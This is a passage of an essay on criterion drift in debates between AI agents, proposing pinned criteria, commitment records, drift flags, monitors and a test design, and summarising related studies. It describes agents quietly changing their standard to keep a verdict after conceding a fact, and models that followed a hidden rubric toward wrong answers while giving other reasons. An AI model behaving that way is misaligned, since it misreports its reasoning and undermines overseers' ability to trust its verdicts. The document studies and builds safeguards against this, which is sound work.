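In both the hiring experiments and the grading study, people changed the standard after seeing the cases. The hirers did so out of bias, but the graders were at least partly learning. An observer who sees only that the standard changed can't tell bias from learning. Forbidding every change would prevent the learning, while allowing every change would leave agents as free to drift as before.

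Part of the answer is to do some of the learning early. Before pinning anything, the team could run a practice debate about a library that it accepted or rejected last year. If the agents bring up slow requests there, the team can decide how much they matter before it knows whom the decision will help. This won't catch a consideration that only the new case raises, so the operator also needs a procedure for amendments:

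1. The agent writes out the old text and the new text in full, with any limits as numbers. "900 ms is too slow" doesn't qualify, because it names no limit.
2. The agent gives a reason that would be equally good whichever option it favoured. If possible, someone who hasn't seen the options' figures decides whether the reason is sound.
3. The agents apply the new criterion to every option, including the one they would be left with if they rejected the others.
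4. The final report gives the verdict under the pinned criterion and under the amended one, and the operator chooses between them.

Suppose A uses this procedure for the 900 ms finding. It proposes keeping the limit on the median and adding a requirement that no more than 1 in 1,000 requests take longer than 500 ms. It justifies this by citing the team's target, set long before the debate, that at least nine in ten page loads should have no request longer than 500 ms.

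At 100 independent requests per page load, 63% of page loads would include a slow request, so the library misses that target badly. If only 1 request in 1,000 were slow, the share would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, just inside the target. The reason is not about either library and would have been equally good before the benchmark, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

A must then apply its criterion to both options. Rejecting the new library means keeping the current library, so the team measures the current library too. The figures here are invented.

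| | Median | Requests over 500 ms | Pinned criterion | Amended criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New library | 180 ms | 1 in 100 | Pass | Fail |
| Current library | 230 ms | 1 in 50 | Fail | Fail |

The pinned criterion favors adopting the new library. The new library fails the amended criterion, as A wanted, but the team's current library fails it by a wider margin. If A had applied the amendment only to the new library, the team would have seen a well-argued case for rejecting it and might have kept a library that is worse on both measures. With the full table, the team could accept the amendment and still install the new library while looking for a better one.

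An agent can give a good reason for an amendment without having proposed it for that reason. A may have searched for objections only because it was losing, and it would probably have said nothing about slow requests if they had counted against its own side. Even if every amendment is sound individually, the losing side may propose most of them. Reporting both verdicts shows the operator when the outcome depends on a change made after the facts were known, but it doesn't remove this bias.

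Once the operator accepts an amendment, it is probably better to start a new debate than to continue the old one. On the 125 tasks of Zhang and colleagues, an agent given the exact final requirements scored 0.549 when the old conversation was still in view and 0.778 when it saw only those requirements. Length by itself had lowered scores only slightly, so the outdated requirements and the conclusions drawn from them probably caused some of the drop.

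Agents can also retain a new value but apply it in the wrong place. In function-calling tasks, a common mistake was to put a replacement value in the wrong slot. A debater could similarly apply the new 500 ms limit to the median. A fresh debate should therefore start with the amended pin and the facts everyone has accepted, without the old arguments. The old transcript should still be kept in the record.

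No study appears to have tested an amendment procedure of this kind in debates between agents.

### The same rubric applied more or less strictly

Verdicts can differ even when the criteria stay fixed, because written criteria don't settle how strictly a judge will apply them. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave model judges a fixed set of criteria and a five-point scale to score 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of English news articles. Human graders had already scored both sets.

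In the main experiment, a strict judge and a lenient judge scored each text separately. They then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over four rounds, and the final score was the average of the two. The same model played both parts. Song and colleagues also tested each role alone, a single judge with no special role, and a debate between two neutral judges. The table shows average scores across six models. (The lenient judge's averages come from its reported distance from the human graders.)

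| Who scored the texts | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Two neutral judges, after debate | 3.25 | 3.96 |
| Strict and lenient judges, after debate | 2.90 | 3.83 |

On the essays, the judge's role alone changed the average score by 0.84 points on a five-point scale. The debating pairs finished closer to the strict judge than to the lenient one. They averaged 2.90 on the essays and 3.83 on the summaries, while the midpoints between the two judges were 3.15 and 3.95. The pairs' rankings of the texts also agreed less with the human graders' rankings than the single judge's did.

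The judges could agree without applying the rubric well. When Qwen3.5-9B played both roles on the essays, the gap between the judges' scores shrank from 1.00 to 0.09 after one round, but they settled on scores far below the human ones. The effect varied greatly by model. With Gemma 3 27B, the pair's average stayed between 3.50 and 3.57, almost exactly matching the human scores, while with Qwen3.5-27B it started at 2.76 and fell to 2.32. An operator who changes models may therefore change the effective standard even if the pinned criterion stays the same.

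The prompts explain part of the difference. For the essays, the strict judge is told to assume that the text has flaws and to give 3 or less without specific evidence of quality, while the lenient judge is told to give 3 or more unless there is an obvious flaw. These are opposite burdens of proof, and the shared rubric ruled out neither. Specifying the burden of proof in advance would address that part of the difference, but it would not settle where a "minor" weakness, which the rubric allows in a text that earns a 4, becomes a "major" one that reduces the score to a 2.

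The published prompts for the later rounds repeat the criteria but leave out the descriptions of what each score means. Fixing the criterion in advance is meant to prevent this sort of omission, though the judges may still have been able to see the first prompt. The omission can't explain most of the drop, because the two neutral judges were also missing the descriptions and stayed close to the single judge.

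The judges kept the same written criteria and had no verdict to protect from a correction, so none of this is criterion drift. It does suggest that the safest criteria to pin are those that leave little to the judge's severity. A median of 180 ms is below a limit of 200 ms however severe the judge is, but whether documentation is "good" depends on the judge. For a rule like "the documentation must be good", the operator can attach two worked examples, one that just passes and one that just fails, although Song and colleagues didn't test this. Their results give more support to having a neutral judge do the scoring. Debaters with assigned sides have a reason to read the same words strictly or leniently, depending on whose option is under discussion.

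## Recording commitments and flagging changes during the debate

A pinned criterion fixes the rule before the debate starts. Showing that an agent has departed from that rule also requires a record of what the agent has accepted since then. The transcript contains this information, but it is spread over many messages, and by the last round the agents may no longer be able to see an earlier concession.

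In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin gave each speaker a commitment store, a running list of the statements that the speaker has to stand by. A statement goes into the store when the speaker asserts it or accepts it from the other side, and comes out when the speaker takes it back. Commitments are public and need not match the speaker's beliefs. That suits language models, since an operator can read what an agent wrote but can't easily find out what it believes, if anything.

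Agent A's store for the library debate might look like this, with the team's rule entered as one of A's commitments.

| After this step | Facts | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's opening | The median is 240 ms | Adopt if the median is at most 200 ms, otherwise reject | Reject |
| A accepts B's correction | The median is 180 ms | The same | Reject, until A says otherwise |
| A argues again | The median is 180 ms, and the slowest 1% of requests take 900 ms | The same | Reject |

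The entries conflict from the second row on, because a median of 180 ms and the rule together imply "adopt". Hamblin allows a speaker to demand that the other resolve plainly inconsistent commitments, and the proper answer is to give one of them up. B can make this demand only because the store contains the rule. Without the rule column, A's facts would be compatible with its verdict.

Walton and Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), distinguish assertions from concessions. A speaker has to defend an assertion on request, but only has to let the opponent argue from a concession. Since A has conceded the 180 ms, B can use that figure as a premise without proving it again.

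Walton and Krabbe also compare rules for retraction. A concession is final in a strict dialogue, but in a permissive one the speaker may withdraw it and must then resolve any other commitments that conflict with the withdrawal. The library debate probably needs both. A should be free to withdraw the 180 ms if it finds a fault in the benchmark, because nobody gains from holding an agent to a false figure. But the rule belongs to the team, so A can only propose an amendment to it.

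Speakers can also have commitments they have never voiced, which Walton and Krabbe call "dark-side" commitments. In a debate without pinned criteria, most criteria are probably unvoiced. Whoever keeps the commitment store can enter a criterion they have inferred, mark it as inferred, and ask the agent to confirm it.

### Asking an earlier copy what it meant

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, whose decision determines which one is rewarded. The judge may be unable to answer the question alone, but might be able to follow the dispute until it narrows to a point simple enough to check. The proposal relies on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie when the debaters are evenly matched.

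A dishonest debater can exploit ambiguity by making a claim with two meanings, waiting for the objection, and then choosing the meaning that escapes it. *Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this tactic in practice debates between people and proposes a form of cross-examination to counter it, in which a debater may question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the objection, so it can't tailor its answer to avoid it. If that answer conflicts with the opponent's current position, the judge can count the conflict against the opponent.

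With language models, it is easy to check what a debater would have said earlier in the debate. The operator makes a copy of A that has seen the conversation only up to the end of A's opening message, and B asks the copy, "Which measurement would show that the library is fast enough?" If the copy answers "a median of at most 200 ms", A can hardly claim that it always meant the slowest requests. The copy's answer is only evidence of what A would have said, and another copy might answer differently because models choose their words partly at random. Asking several copies would show how much the answer varies. An operator can also question agents privately to measure drift.

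Barnes and Christiano described a limit of the method later the same year, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate. Cross-examination doesn't help much, since the earlier copy can truthfully say it doesn't know where the flaw is. A changed criterion should be easier to expose, because B only has to show two different statements of the rule. But no study appears to have tested cross-examination on agents that concede a fact but keep their verdict.

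### What current record designs leave out

Several recent systems keep a more structured record than a transcript. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI), in which four agents label their moves with any of 14 acts, such as PROPOSE, CHALLENGE and GROUND (supporting a point with evidence). The program rejects moves that don't fit the required format and prompts the agent again.

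Two of the acts come close to a change of criterion. REFRAME changes how the group sees the problem, and UPDATE revises an agent's own position. A's message about the slowest requests does neither openly, since A keeps its position and writes as if the problem were the same. A could validly label the message CLARIFY, which is meant for removing ambiguity.

In DCI, the operator lists criteria at the start, and agents can suggest others along with their first proposals. At the end, the agents score the remaining options on each criterion. The program multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, the agent's confidence and some other factors, then adds up the results. A standard that A only mentions in discussion therefore doesn't enter the formula directly. But A could give the library a low score for "response time" because of its slowest requests, and the program would count that score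 like any other.

The labels make the debate easier to audit, but there is little evidence that they improve its decisions. On 45 tasks, a model judge gave DCI an average of 8.24 out of 10, compared with 7.75 for unstructured debate and 8.84 for a single agent. When Prakash left out five routine tasks, DCI's lead over unstructured debate was 0.95 points. DCI used about 62 times as much text as the single agent. A version without the labels scored 8.32 on 25 tasks, so removing them did not visibly lower the score. DCI's clearest advantage was that every session ended with a record of the chosen option, the remaining objections and the conditions for reopening the decision, and 98% of sessions included a minority report.

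Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, take the agent's stance out of the agent's hands. Their program extracts arguments from each message, scores their strength, and calculates a stance S between −1 (against) and 1 (for) on one proposition. It then tells the model how strongly to argue. The calculation is

L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ), and S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

where pᵢ is 1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, sᵢ is its strength from 0 to 1, and γᵢ is a weight that the researcher sets. One weight applies to the arguments an agent starts with and another to those that come up later.

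Suppose the proposition is "the team should adopt the library", and every argument has a strength of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5. Each argument then moves L by ln 1.4, or about 0.34. A starts with one argument against, the 240 ms median, which gives S = −0.17. B's correction counts as an argument in favour and brings S to 0. The 900 ms argument brings S back to −0.17.

An auditor can see exactly which arguments moved A's stance, which is an improvement on a transcript. But the calculation gives the third argument full weight, although the team's rule gives it none. The refuted 240 ms claim also still counts, because the program decides what to archive by comparing each new argument only with similar ones on the same side. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that two agents can share a stance for different reasons, and that S doesn't capture value trade-offs or partial agreement on sub-issues. S therefore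 leaves out most of what makes up a criterion.

*Auditable Public Artifacts for Model-Independent Deliberation* (Mashayekhi, 2026) describes the most formal of these designs. It is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress dated August 2026 that expires in February 2027. It defines seven types of entry for a shared record: claim, evidence, objection, revision, decision, failure and termination. An agent can't edit an entry once it has been accepted into the record. To correct one, the agent adds a revision that points back to the original. Each entry's identifier is a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so altering the text also changes the code.

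The draft has no entry type for a criterion, but an operator could adapt the existing ones. The pin could be a claim, an amendment a revision of that claim, and a drift flag an objection. An objection may be "blocking", in which case the group can't close its decision until someone has publicly dealt with the objection. The draft also says that a majority vote must not hide an unresolved blocking objection, which would matter in a debate where all the other agents had accepted A's new rule. (An operator who tried this would find that the format rejects decimals, so a weight of 0.6 would have to go in as text or as 6 out of 10.)

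A could get around this record by entering "the library is too slow" as a new claim instead of a revision. The hashes would all be correct, and the format would not show that the meaning of "too slow" had changed. Mashayekhi reports one completed twelve-round exchange between different models, a larger trial that stopped in its second round, and tests of a single implementation. This is too little evidence to show that the format works in practice.

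### From a concession to a flag

A record helps only if someone compares its entries. The obvious time is just after a concession, when an agent has most reason to change its criterion. ClawHub's *Structured Multi-Agent Deliberation*, a practitioner's template that gives no test results, lists "silent goal-departure" as a failure. It typically schedules a drift check every five rounds, so a debate of two or three rounds would end before the first check.

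The following procedure is a proposal that follows from the definition of criterion drift, and no one appears to have tested it.

1. When an agent accepts a correction, quote the sentence, add the new fact to the agent's commitments and strike out the fact it replaces.
2. When the agent next gives its verdict, extract the criterion it now uses. Fill in the same headings as in the pin, and write "not stated" where the agent has left something open.
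3. Apply the pinned criterion to the facts the agent has accepted. If it still supports the verdict, log any new criterion but don't raise a flag.
4. If the pinned criterion no longer supports the verdict, compare the two criteria. If they match, the agent has contradicted itself, and the notice should say so.
5. If they differ, raise a drift flag that names each changed part and quotes both versions.
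6. Require the agent to respond in its next message. It must withdraw the new criterion, propose it as an amendment, or show that nothing has changed.
7. Have someone without a side decide whether the response is adequate, and record the decision. The debate can't end while the flag is open.

The log in step 3 prevents a later dispute. Suppose the first correction puts the median at 210 ms, so the library still fails, and A adds a complaint about the slowest requests. If a second correction then lowers the median to 180 ms, A could correctly point out that it had raised the slowest requests earlier, but the log would show that they were never part of the pin.

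A program can do the arithmetic in step 3 when the pin is numerical. Steps 1 and 2 need a person or a model to interpret what the agent wrote, and most mistakes are likely to occur there. Yang and colleagues found that their program classified arguments as for or against a proposition with 96.9% accuracy, on clean texts that each contained one argument. Working out an unstated threshold from a message that also contains a concession is much harder.

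This is the flag for the library debate, with A's opening as message 1 and B's correction as message 2.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raised by | The monitor, after message 3 |
| Fact accepted | "You're right, the median is 180 ms" (A, message 3) |
| Pinned criterion | "At most 200 ms means adopt, and more means reject", and "only the median counts towards the verdict" |
| Criterion now in use | "The library is still too slow, since the slowest 1% of requests take 900 ms" (A, message 3) |
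| Parts changed | Quantity, from the median to the slowest 1%. Threshold, from 200 ms to a limit that A has not stated. Priority, since something other than the median now counts |
| Announced as a change | No |
| Verdict under the pin | Adopt |
| A's verdict | Reject |
| Response due | A's next message |
| Status | Open |

To withdraw, A would write that the library passes the pinned rule and that its verdict under that rule is "adopt". A could still mention the 900 ms as something the team should know. To amend, A would have to follow the amendment procedure. The third response isn't available to A, because only the median counts under the pinned rule.

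The third response could succeed in another case. The pin defines response time as running "from sending a request to receiving the whole reply". Suppose A had said that B's 180 ms covered only the time until the first part of the reply arrived. A monitor might mistake that for a new measure and raise a flag. A could then quote the pin to show that the monitor was wrong.

If the team's rule isn't pinned, the monitor can only compare an agent's messages with its earlier ones, so a flag can show that the agent was inconsistent but not that it broke the rule.

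### Who may raise a flag, and who may close it

Any participant should be able to raise a flag, including the agent that changed its criterion. When an agent announces its own change, the others don't have to detect it. Opponents have a strong reason to look for changes, but also a reason to raise flags merely to slow the other side down. The three-agent version of the library debate has no opponent, because all three agents switch to the slowest requests together.

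The operator therefore needs a monitor, either a person or another model, that has no verdict to defend and runs the procedure after every concession. A copy of the debaters' model is the cheapest choice, but it may accept the same redefinitions the debaters do. The monitor should see the pin and the relevant messages, but it doesn't need to know which verdict the operator hopes for.

Neither the agent being questioned nor its opponent should decide whether a response is adequate. The judge can decide when the issue is whether the criterion has changed. When the agent proposes an amendment, the operator has to decide, because the judge's task is to apply the pinned rule. Mashayekhi's draft requires a public answer to a blocking objection but sets no standard for settling the dispute.

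Limiting flags to one per changed part is also sensible, and a participant who wants to reopen a closed flag should have to point to a later message. Otherwise a losing debater could keep the debate open indefinitely.

### How agents respond to an open contradiction

The procedure assumes that an agent will do something useful when it reads a flag. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this assumption. The researchers simulated the case of a child who suddenly developed severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Copies of GPT-4o, by now an old model, played a pediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist. Each specialist met a moderator, who often played the child's parent, and wrote notes in a shared medical record. After each meeting, the researchers privately asked the specialist whether an infection had triggered the illness.

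Moore and colleagues noticed that the specialists changed their beliefs most reliably when a contradiction was made explicit by the moderator, a prompt asking for reflection, or a record form that required the agent to reconcile conflicting information. They don't say how often this happened. A drift flag makes a contradiction explicit in much the same way, by showing the old rule, the new rule and the accepted fact together.

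In one conversation they print, the pediatrician agent holds out when the parent asks why it won't test for strep, a common throat infection. It replies that guidelines advise against testing without current symptoms, and that a positive result wouldn't prove what caused the illness. When the parent asks whether a positive result would at least be suspicious, the pediatrician says there are no clear diagnostic criteria linking strep to such symptoms. The pediatrician has moved from objecting to the test to objecting that there is no standard for interpreting the result. It hasn't conceded a fact that would reverse its verdict, so this isn't criterion drift, but the exchange shows that an agent can respond to a direct challenge by giving another reason.

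The source's authority seems to matter too. All the agents assumed that the child needed a current infection for the diagnosis, although some other illnesses that follow infections can be diagnosed without one. Documents and prompts did little to change this assumption until the researchers inserted a fictitious article from the American Academy of Pediatrics. A flag that quotes the operator's pin may therefore work better than an opponent's complaint, but an agent may also obey a mistaken flag.

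Early notes in the shared record strongly influenced later specialists even when new evidence contradicted them, and hiding those notes reduced the effect. A flag that the judge has rejected could similarly keep influencing the other agents, leaving them with the impression that A cheated. It would be safer to keep closed flags in the archive but remove them from the agents' prompts.

### An existing detector, for a broader failure

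The closest thing to a tested drift detector comes from Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*. They study problem drift, a debate's gradual departure from the task it was set. In their main experiment, three copies of Llama 3.1 70B with different expert roles discussed each question for seven rounds and voted on an answer after every round. The researchers scored each answer against a reference and defined the change from one round to the next as

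FOCUSᵣ = M(ŷᵣ, y) − M(ŷᵣ₋₁, y)

where ŷᵣ is the group's answer in round r, y is the reference answer, and M is a score from 0 to 1. A debate has problem drift when these changes add up to less than zero. The table compares the answers after the seventh round with those after the first, for all ten sets of tasks.

| Set | Task | Ended worse (%) | Ended better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETPC | Paraphrase a sentence | 69.5 | 26.5 |
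| XSum | Summarise an article in one sentence | 54.1 | 37.9 |
| WMT19 | Translate between German and English | 69.9 | 13.2 |
| StrategyQA | Answer questions that need several steps | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| WinoGrande | Fill in a blank using common sense | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| AQUA-RAT | Solve algebra problems | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| GPQA | Answer expert science questions | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer hard knowledge questions | 8.7 | 4.0 |
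| ETHICS | Judge everyday moral cases | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| IFEval | Follow precise instructions | 11.8 | 6.1 |

Depending on the task, 76% to 89% of debates on the three writing tasks got worse at some point, compared with 7% to 21% on the others. These figures include debates that later recovered. The writing figures are inflated because those tasks are scored by similarity to a reference text, so changing one acceptable word for another can count as drift. On the multiple-choice tasks, a drop means the group gave up a correct answer. Most debates that drifted did not recover, with recovery rates ranging from about 9% in translation to 45% on the moral cases.

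In a later run with GPT-5 mini on MMLU-Pro, 58.9% of debates ended worse. None of the 355 debates stayed correct through all seven rounds, which is so strange for a capable model that the set-up may be part of the cause.

To find the causes, eight experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates. They could give an excerpt more than one label.

| Cause | What it includes | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress | Repetition, circular discussion | 60 |
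| Low-quality feedback | Excessive criticism or agreement | 45 |
| Lack of clarity | Overanalysis, insignificant changes | 43 |
| Task non-compliance | Going off topic, ignoring instructions | 35 |
| Knowledge gap | Invented facts, unsupported assumptions | 28 |
| Logical error | Faulty reasoning, lack of common sense | 28 |
| Low-quality engagement | Poor collaboration, minimal participation | 25 |
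| Linguistic error | Bad grammar, garbled text | 23 |
| Other | Anything else | 8 |
| None | The expert saw no problem drift | 29 |

A changed criterion isn't among the causes. It might fall under task non-compliance or "other", but it would have been hard to spot because each excerpt contained only the round in which the answer got worse and the round before it. This usually left out any rule from the opening message.

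In one of the printed debates, the agents lose track of the question. A woman dusts her dresser more often than her fan because one of them "was easier to reach", and the agents have to say which. They first vote correctly for the dresser, although one agent argues for the fan because it was harder to reach. In the next round the others adopt this reasoning, which swaps "easier" for "harder", and the group votes for the fan. A monitor that had the original wording could have caught the swap. Because the verdict also changed, this is problem drift and not the kind of criterion drift studied here.

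The detector, DRIFTJudge, is a model that compares the group's answers from two consecutive rounds and picks the one that better answers the question. If it picks the earlier answer, it reports drift. According to one version of the paper, it caught 50% of the drifting rounds on MMLU-Pro and correctly passed 92% of the others, but only 11% of the rounds it flagged had drifted. The published version gives these figures as 57%, 92% and 15%.

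DRIFTJudge would be of little use for the library. A votes "reject" before and after its concession, so the detector would compare two identical answers, and FOCUS would be zero. An operator could also give it the agents' reasons, but would then have to change the prompt, which covers qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, not whether agents keep to a standard.

When DRIFTJudge reports drift, Becker and colleagues bring in a fourth agent, DRIFTPolicy. They tell it that the discussion "is going badly", give it a list of error types and ask it to advise the other agents. In debates on 373 MMLU-Pro questions, DRIFTPolicy cut the number with unrecovered drift from 36 to 25, a 31% reduction. Rerunning the bad round without DRIFTPolicy's advice reduced it to about 28.

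The abstract of the version that Becker and colleagues published in 2026 repeats the 31% figure, but a table in that version shows drifting debates falling from 49.0 to 39.7, a reduction of only 19%. For that result, reference answers determined when DRIFTPolicy intervened, and an operator in a real debate would not have them.

The effect on accuracy is also unclear. With voting, the groups that had DRIFTPolicy finished at 60.1% and those without it at 55.7%, but the DRIFTPolicy groups were already 3 points ahead after the first round, before it could have had any effect. When the same model used consensus instead of voting, accuracy fell by 4.1 points over the debate with DRIFTPolicy and by 2.2 points without it. Advice from an extra agent may sometimes help return a debate to its task, but these results don't show that it does so reliably.

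### Why many flags will be wrong

A fairly accurate drift detector can still raise more false alarms than true ones if drift is rare. Suppose that 10% of turns contain criterion drift, and that a detector flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the rest (its specificity). In 1,000 turns, 100 contain drift, and the detector flags 80 of those. It also flags 10% of the other 900, which is 90 turns. So 80 of its 170 flags, or 47%, are correct.

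In general, if a share π of turns drift, the share of flags that are right is

π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

Nobody knows the value of π for debates between agents, and it makes a large difference. The table uses the same detector throughout.

| Turns that drift | True flags per 1,000 turns | False flags per 1,000 turns | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
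| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |

DRIFTJudge has poor precision for the same reason. Its published error rates imply that only about 2% of the rounds it checked had drifted. In the earlier version of the paper, it classified 91% of rounds correctly, whereas a detector that never raised an alarm would have classified about 98% correctly.

A false flag wastes time, and a debater might also give in to it, much as Brown and colleagues' model judges sometimes gave in to a false report of an expert's verdict. If DRIFTPolicy flagged a good debate by mistake, the participants would read in its prompt that the debate was going badly. A drift flag should therefore quote the two criteria and include a request for a response, without saying that the agent has done something wrong.

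The best way to reduce false flags is to check fewer turns. Suppose that in 200 of the 1,000 turns an agent has made a concession but kept a verdict that the pin no longer supports, and that these include all 100 drifting turns. If the detector's error rates stay the same, it will raise 80 true flags and 10 false ones, so 89% of its flags will be correct. The error rates might be worse, because the remaining turns are harder to tell apart. But if the pin is numerical, a program can find those 200 turns given the facts the agent has accepted. The agent should explain its verdict in all of them, because it has either changed the rule or contradicted itself.

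For pins that leave more to judgement, the operator could have a second detector review every flag. If both detectors have the same error rates and err independently, they will agree on 64 true flags and 9 false ones in the original 1,000 turns. This raises the share of correct flags to 88%, but it also raises the number of missed changes from 20 to 36. Two copies of one model would probably share many of their mistakes, so the second check would remove fewer false flags than this calculation suggests.

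## Measuring drift and testing a safeguard

No published experiment seems to have tested pins or flags, so the design below is a proposal. Its controls and coding rules come mostly from studies of related behaviour.

### A proposed experiment

The experimenter writes a set of decision questions, each with a rule that a program can apply, and plants a factual error in each. The library question would run like this:

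1. Both agents read the team's rule, with its 200 ms limit on the median.
2. Agent A receives a false benchmark summary with a median of 240 ms. Agent B receives the correct summary, with a median of 180 ms, and the raw timings that prove it.
3. Each agent gives a verdict before reading the other's. A should say "reject", because that follows from its summary. If A often says something else in pilot runs, the experimenter replaces the question.
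4. The agents debate for three rounds, and B shows A the raw timings in the first.
5. After each round, a program privately asks a copy of each agent for its verdict and the rule behind it. The answers stay out of the conversation.

Neither agent has to defend a side, so A can switch to "adopt". Assigning sides in a separate run would probably produce more drift.

Each question also has a twin in which "reject" still holds after the correction, as in the 210 ms version of the library debate. If agents introduce new standards just as often in the twins, they probably aren't doing it to preserve a verdict.

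The experimenter then runs every question in four arms.

| Arm | What the agents get |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | The rule, stated once in the question |
| Pin | The full written pin, repeated in every prompt |
| Flags | The rule stated once, and a monitor that raises drift flags after concessions |
| Pin and flags | Both |

A safeguard could eliminate drift by blocking every change of rule, so the test should include some questions where the team ought to accept a change. Suppose the question adds that at least nine in ten page loads should contain no request over 500 ms, and that 1 request in 100 takes longer than that. If a page sends 100 requests, the library misses that target, as it did when A proposed its amendment, and a limit on slow requests is justified. The library meets the target without an amendment if a page sends a single request, because only 1% of loads are then slow. An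 agent might propose the same amendment in both versions, but the safeguard should allow it only in the 100-request version. People who never see the debates should decide beforehand which amendments are justified.

### What to count

| Outcome | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Drift per concession | Concessions after which the agent changes its criterion and keeps a verdict the old one no longer supports, divided by all concessions that should have reversed the verdict |
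| Share of drift announced | Cases in which the agent names both the old rule and the new one, divided by all cases of drift |
| Correct verdicts | Final verdicts that follow from the original criterion and the true facts, divided by all final verdicts |
| Justified amendments wrongly blocked | Justified amendments that the procedure turns down, divided by all justified amendments that agents propose |

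The justified-change questions need separate scoring, since the original criterion gives the wrong answer there.

Drift per concession can mislead if a safeguard makes agents concede less. For example, in 100 debates without a safeguard, A might concede 80 times and drift after 24 of those concessions, or 30%. In 100 debates with a pin, A might concede only 40 times and drift after 6, or 15%. The drift rate halves, but if A answers correctly whenever it concedes without drifting, and otherwise sticks to "reject", its correct verdicts fall from 56 to 34. The experimenter should therefore also report concessions per debate and drift per debate.

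There is good reason to score the verdicts with a program rather than a model judge. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in several ways. A model judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with a check of the final database in only 56.2% of conversations. Among 120 conversations that people had labelled, 11 contained a change to the database that company policy forbade. The judge passed all 11, while a simple rule caught them by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened.

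Agents may announce only a very small share of their drift. In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) gave two older Gemini models medical questions and a hidden rubric that awarded full marks to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 11 of 40 cases on questions from a medical licensing exam, and in 29 of 35 on one set of chest X-rays. Only 1 of 10 responses that switched on text, and 1 of 134 on images, mentioned the rubric. The others gave clinical reasons. This isn't criterion drift, because nobody had corrected the models and they changed their answers, but it suggests that asking an agent whether it has switched standards would miss most cases.

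### Controls for changes that the debate didn't cause

An agent may change its answer, or its reasons, just because someone asks again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* separated these changes from those caused by peer influence, and found that more than a third of answers changed without any peer influence. Each agent started from the same first answer in all three conditions, so the experimenters could set aside the answers that changed on reflection alone. Of the remaining answers, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer once the agent saw what its peers had chosen.

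The proportion of answers that changed on reflection varied from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus, so each model in a drift experiment needs its own control. The wording of the prompt also affected how often answers changed. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A drift flag also prompts an agent to look again, so in the arms without flags the monitor should send a neutral message of similar length at the same point. Otherwise the experimenter can't tell whether the flag worked because it named a changed criterion or because it interrupted the agent.

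Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used two other controls. Groups of six agents, playing Korean citizens, discussed policy questions for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and the exchanges looked like real deliberation, with agents increasingly answering each other's points. In the first control, a "sealed monologue", each agent went through the same rounds but saw only its own earlier turns. For five of the six models, the groups ended up split in nearly the same way as after discussion. In the second control, agents answered the survey again without speaking, and 16% of answers changed for the main model, GPT-6-sol.

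In the library case, a sealed control would have the operator give A the corrected benchmark directly and then let A write its three messages alone. If A drifts as often alone as it does against B, the pressure of debate isn't the cause. A fixed criterion could still help, but flags raised by an opponent would help less, since most of the change would come from A's own writing.

Jang and colleagues also found that agents changed sides far less often after restating their starting position in one line. The effect disappeared when the agents could not see their own turns before answering the survey. Making A repeat its verdict in every round might therefore create some of the stubbornness the experiment is meant to measure, which is why the private questions in step 5 go to a copy. The pin's verdict form might have the same effect, and one way to check is to run some debates in which A fills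 it in only at the end.

A private question can also help show whether peer influence caused an agent's answer in a single debate. In one of Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues' experiments, two peers asserted the same wrong answer, and the agent under test adopted it in 15 of 40 cases. A "referee" then asked that agent the question again without the transcript, and raised an alarm if the agent had agreed with its peers in the group but answered differently alone. The researchers also ran the same debates with peers who asserted the correct answer, so that any alarm would be false. The referee raised 7 alarms in 65 cases. A cruder detector that flagged all agreement with peers could not separate influence from honest agreement.

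The same method would work on drift if the copy of A instead received the question, the rule and the accepted figure of 180 ms, but none of the debate. If the copy applies the median rule and answers "adopt" while A rejects the library over its slowest requests, something in the conversation changed A's standard. It might have been B's argument or A's own first verdict, and the sealed control helps to tell which.

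Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues withdrew five of their own comparisons after noticing that the measures could not have failed. The same problem could easily arise in a drift experiment that counts a case as drift only when the monitor has flagged it. The monitor would then have perfect recall in the flags arm by definition, and the other arms would show no drift. The experiment therefore has to identify drift independently of the monitor.

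### Getting coders to agree on what changed

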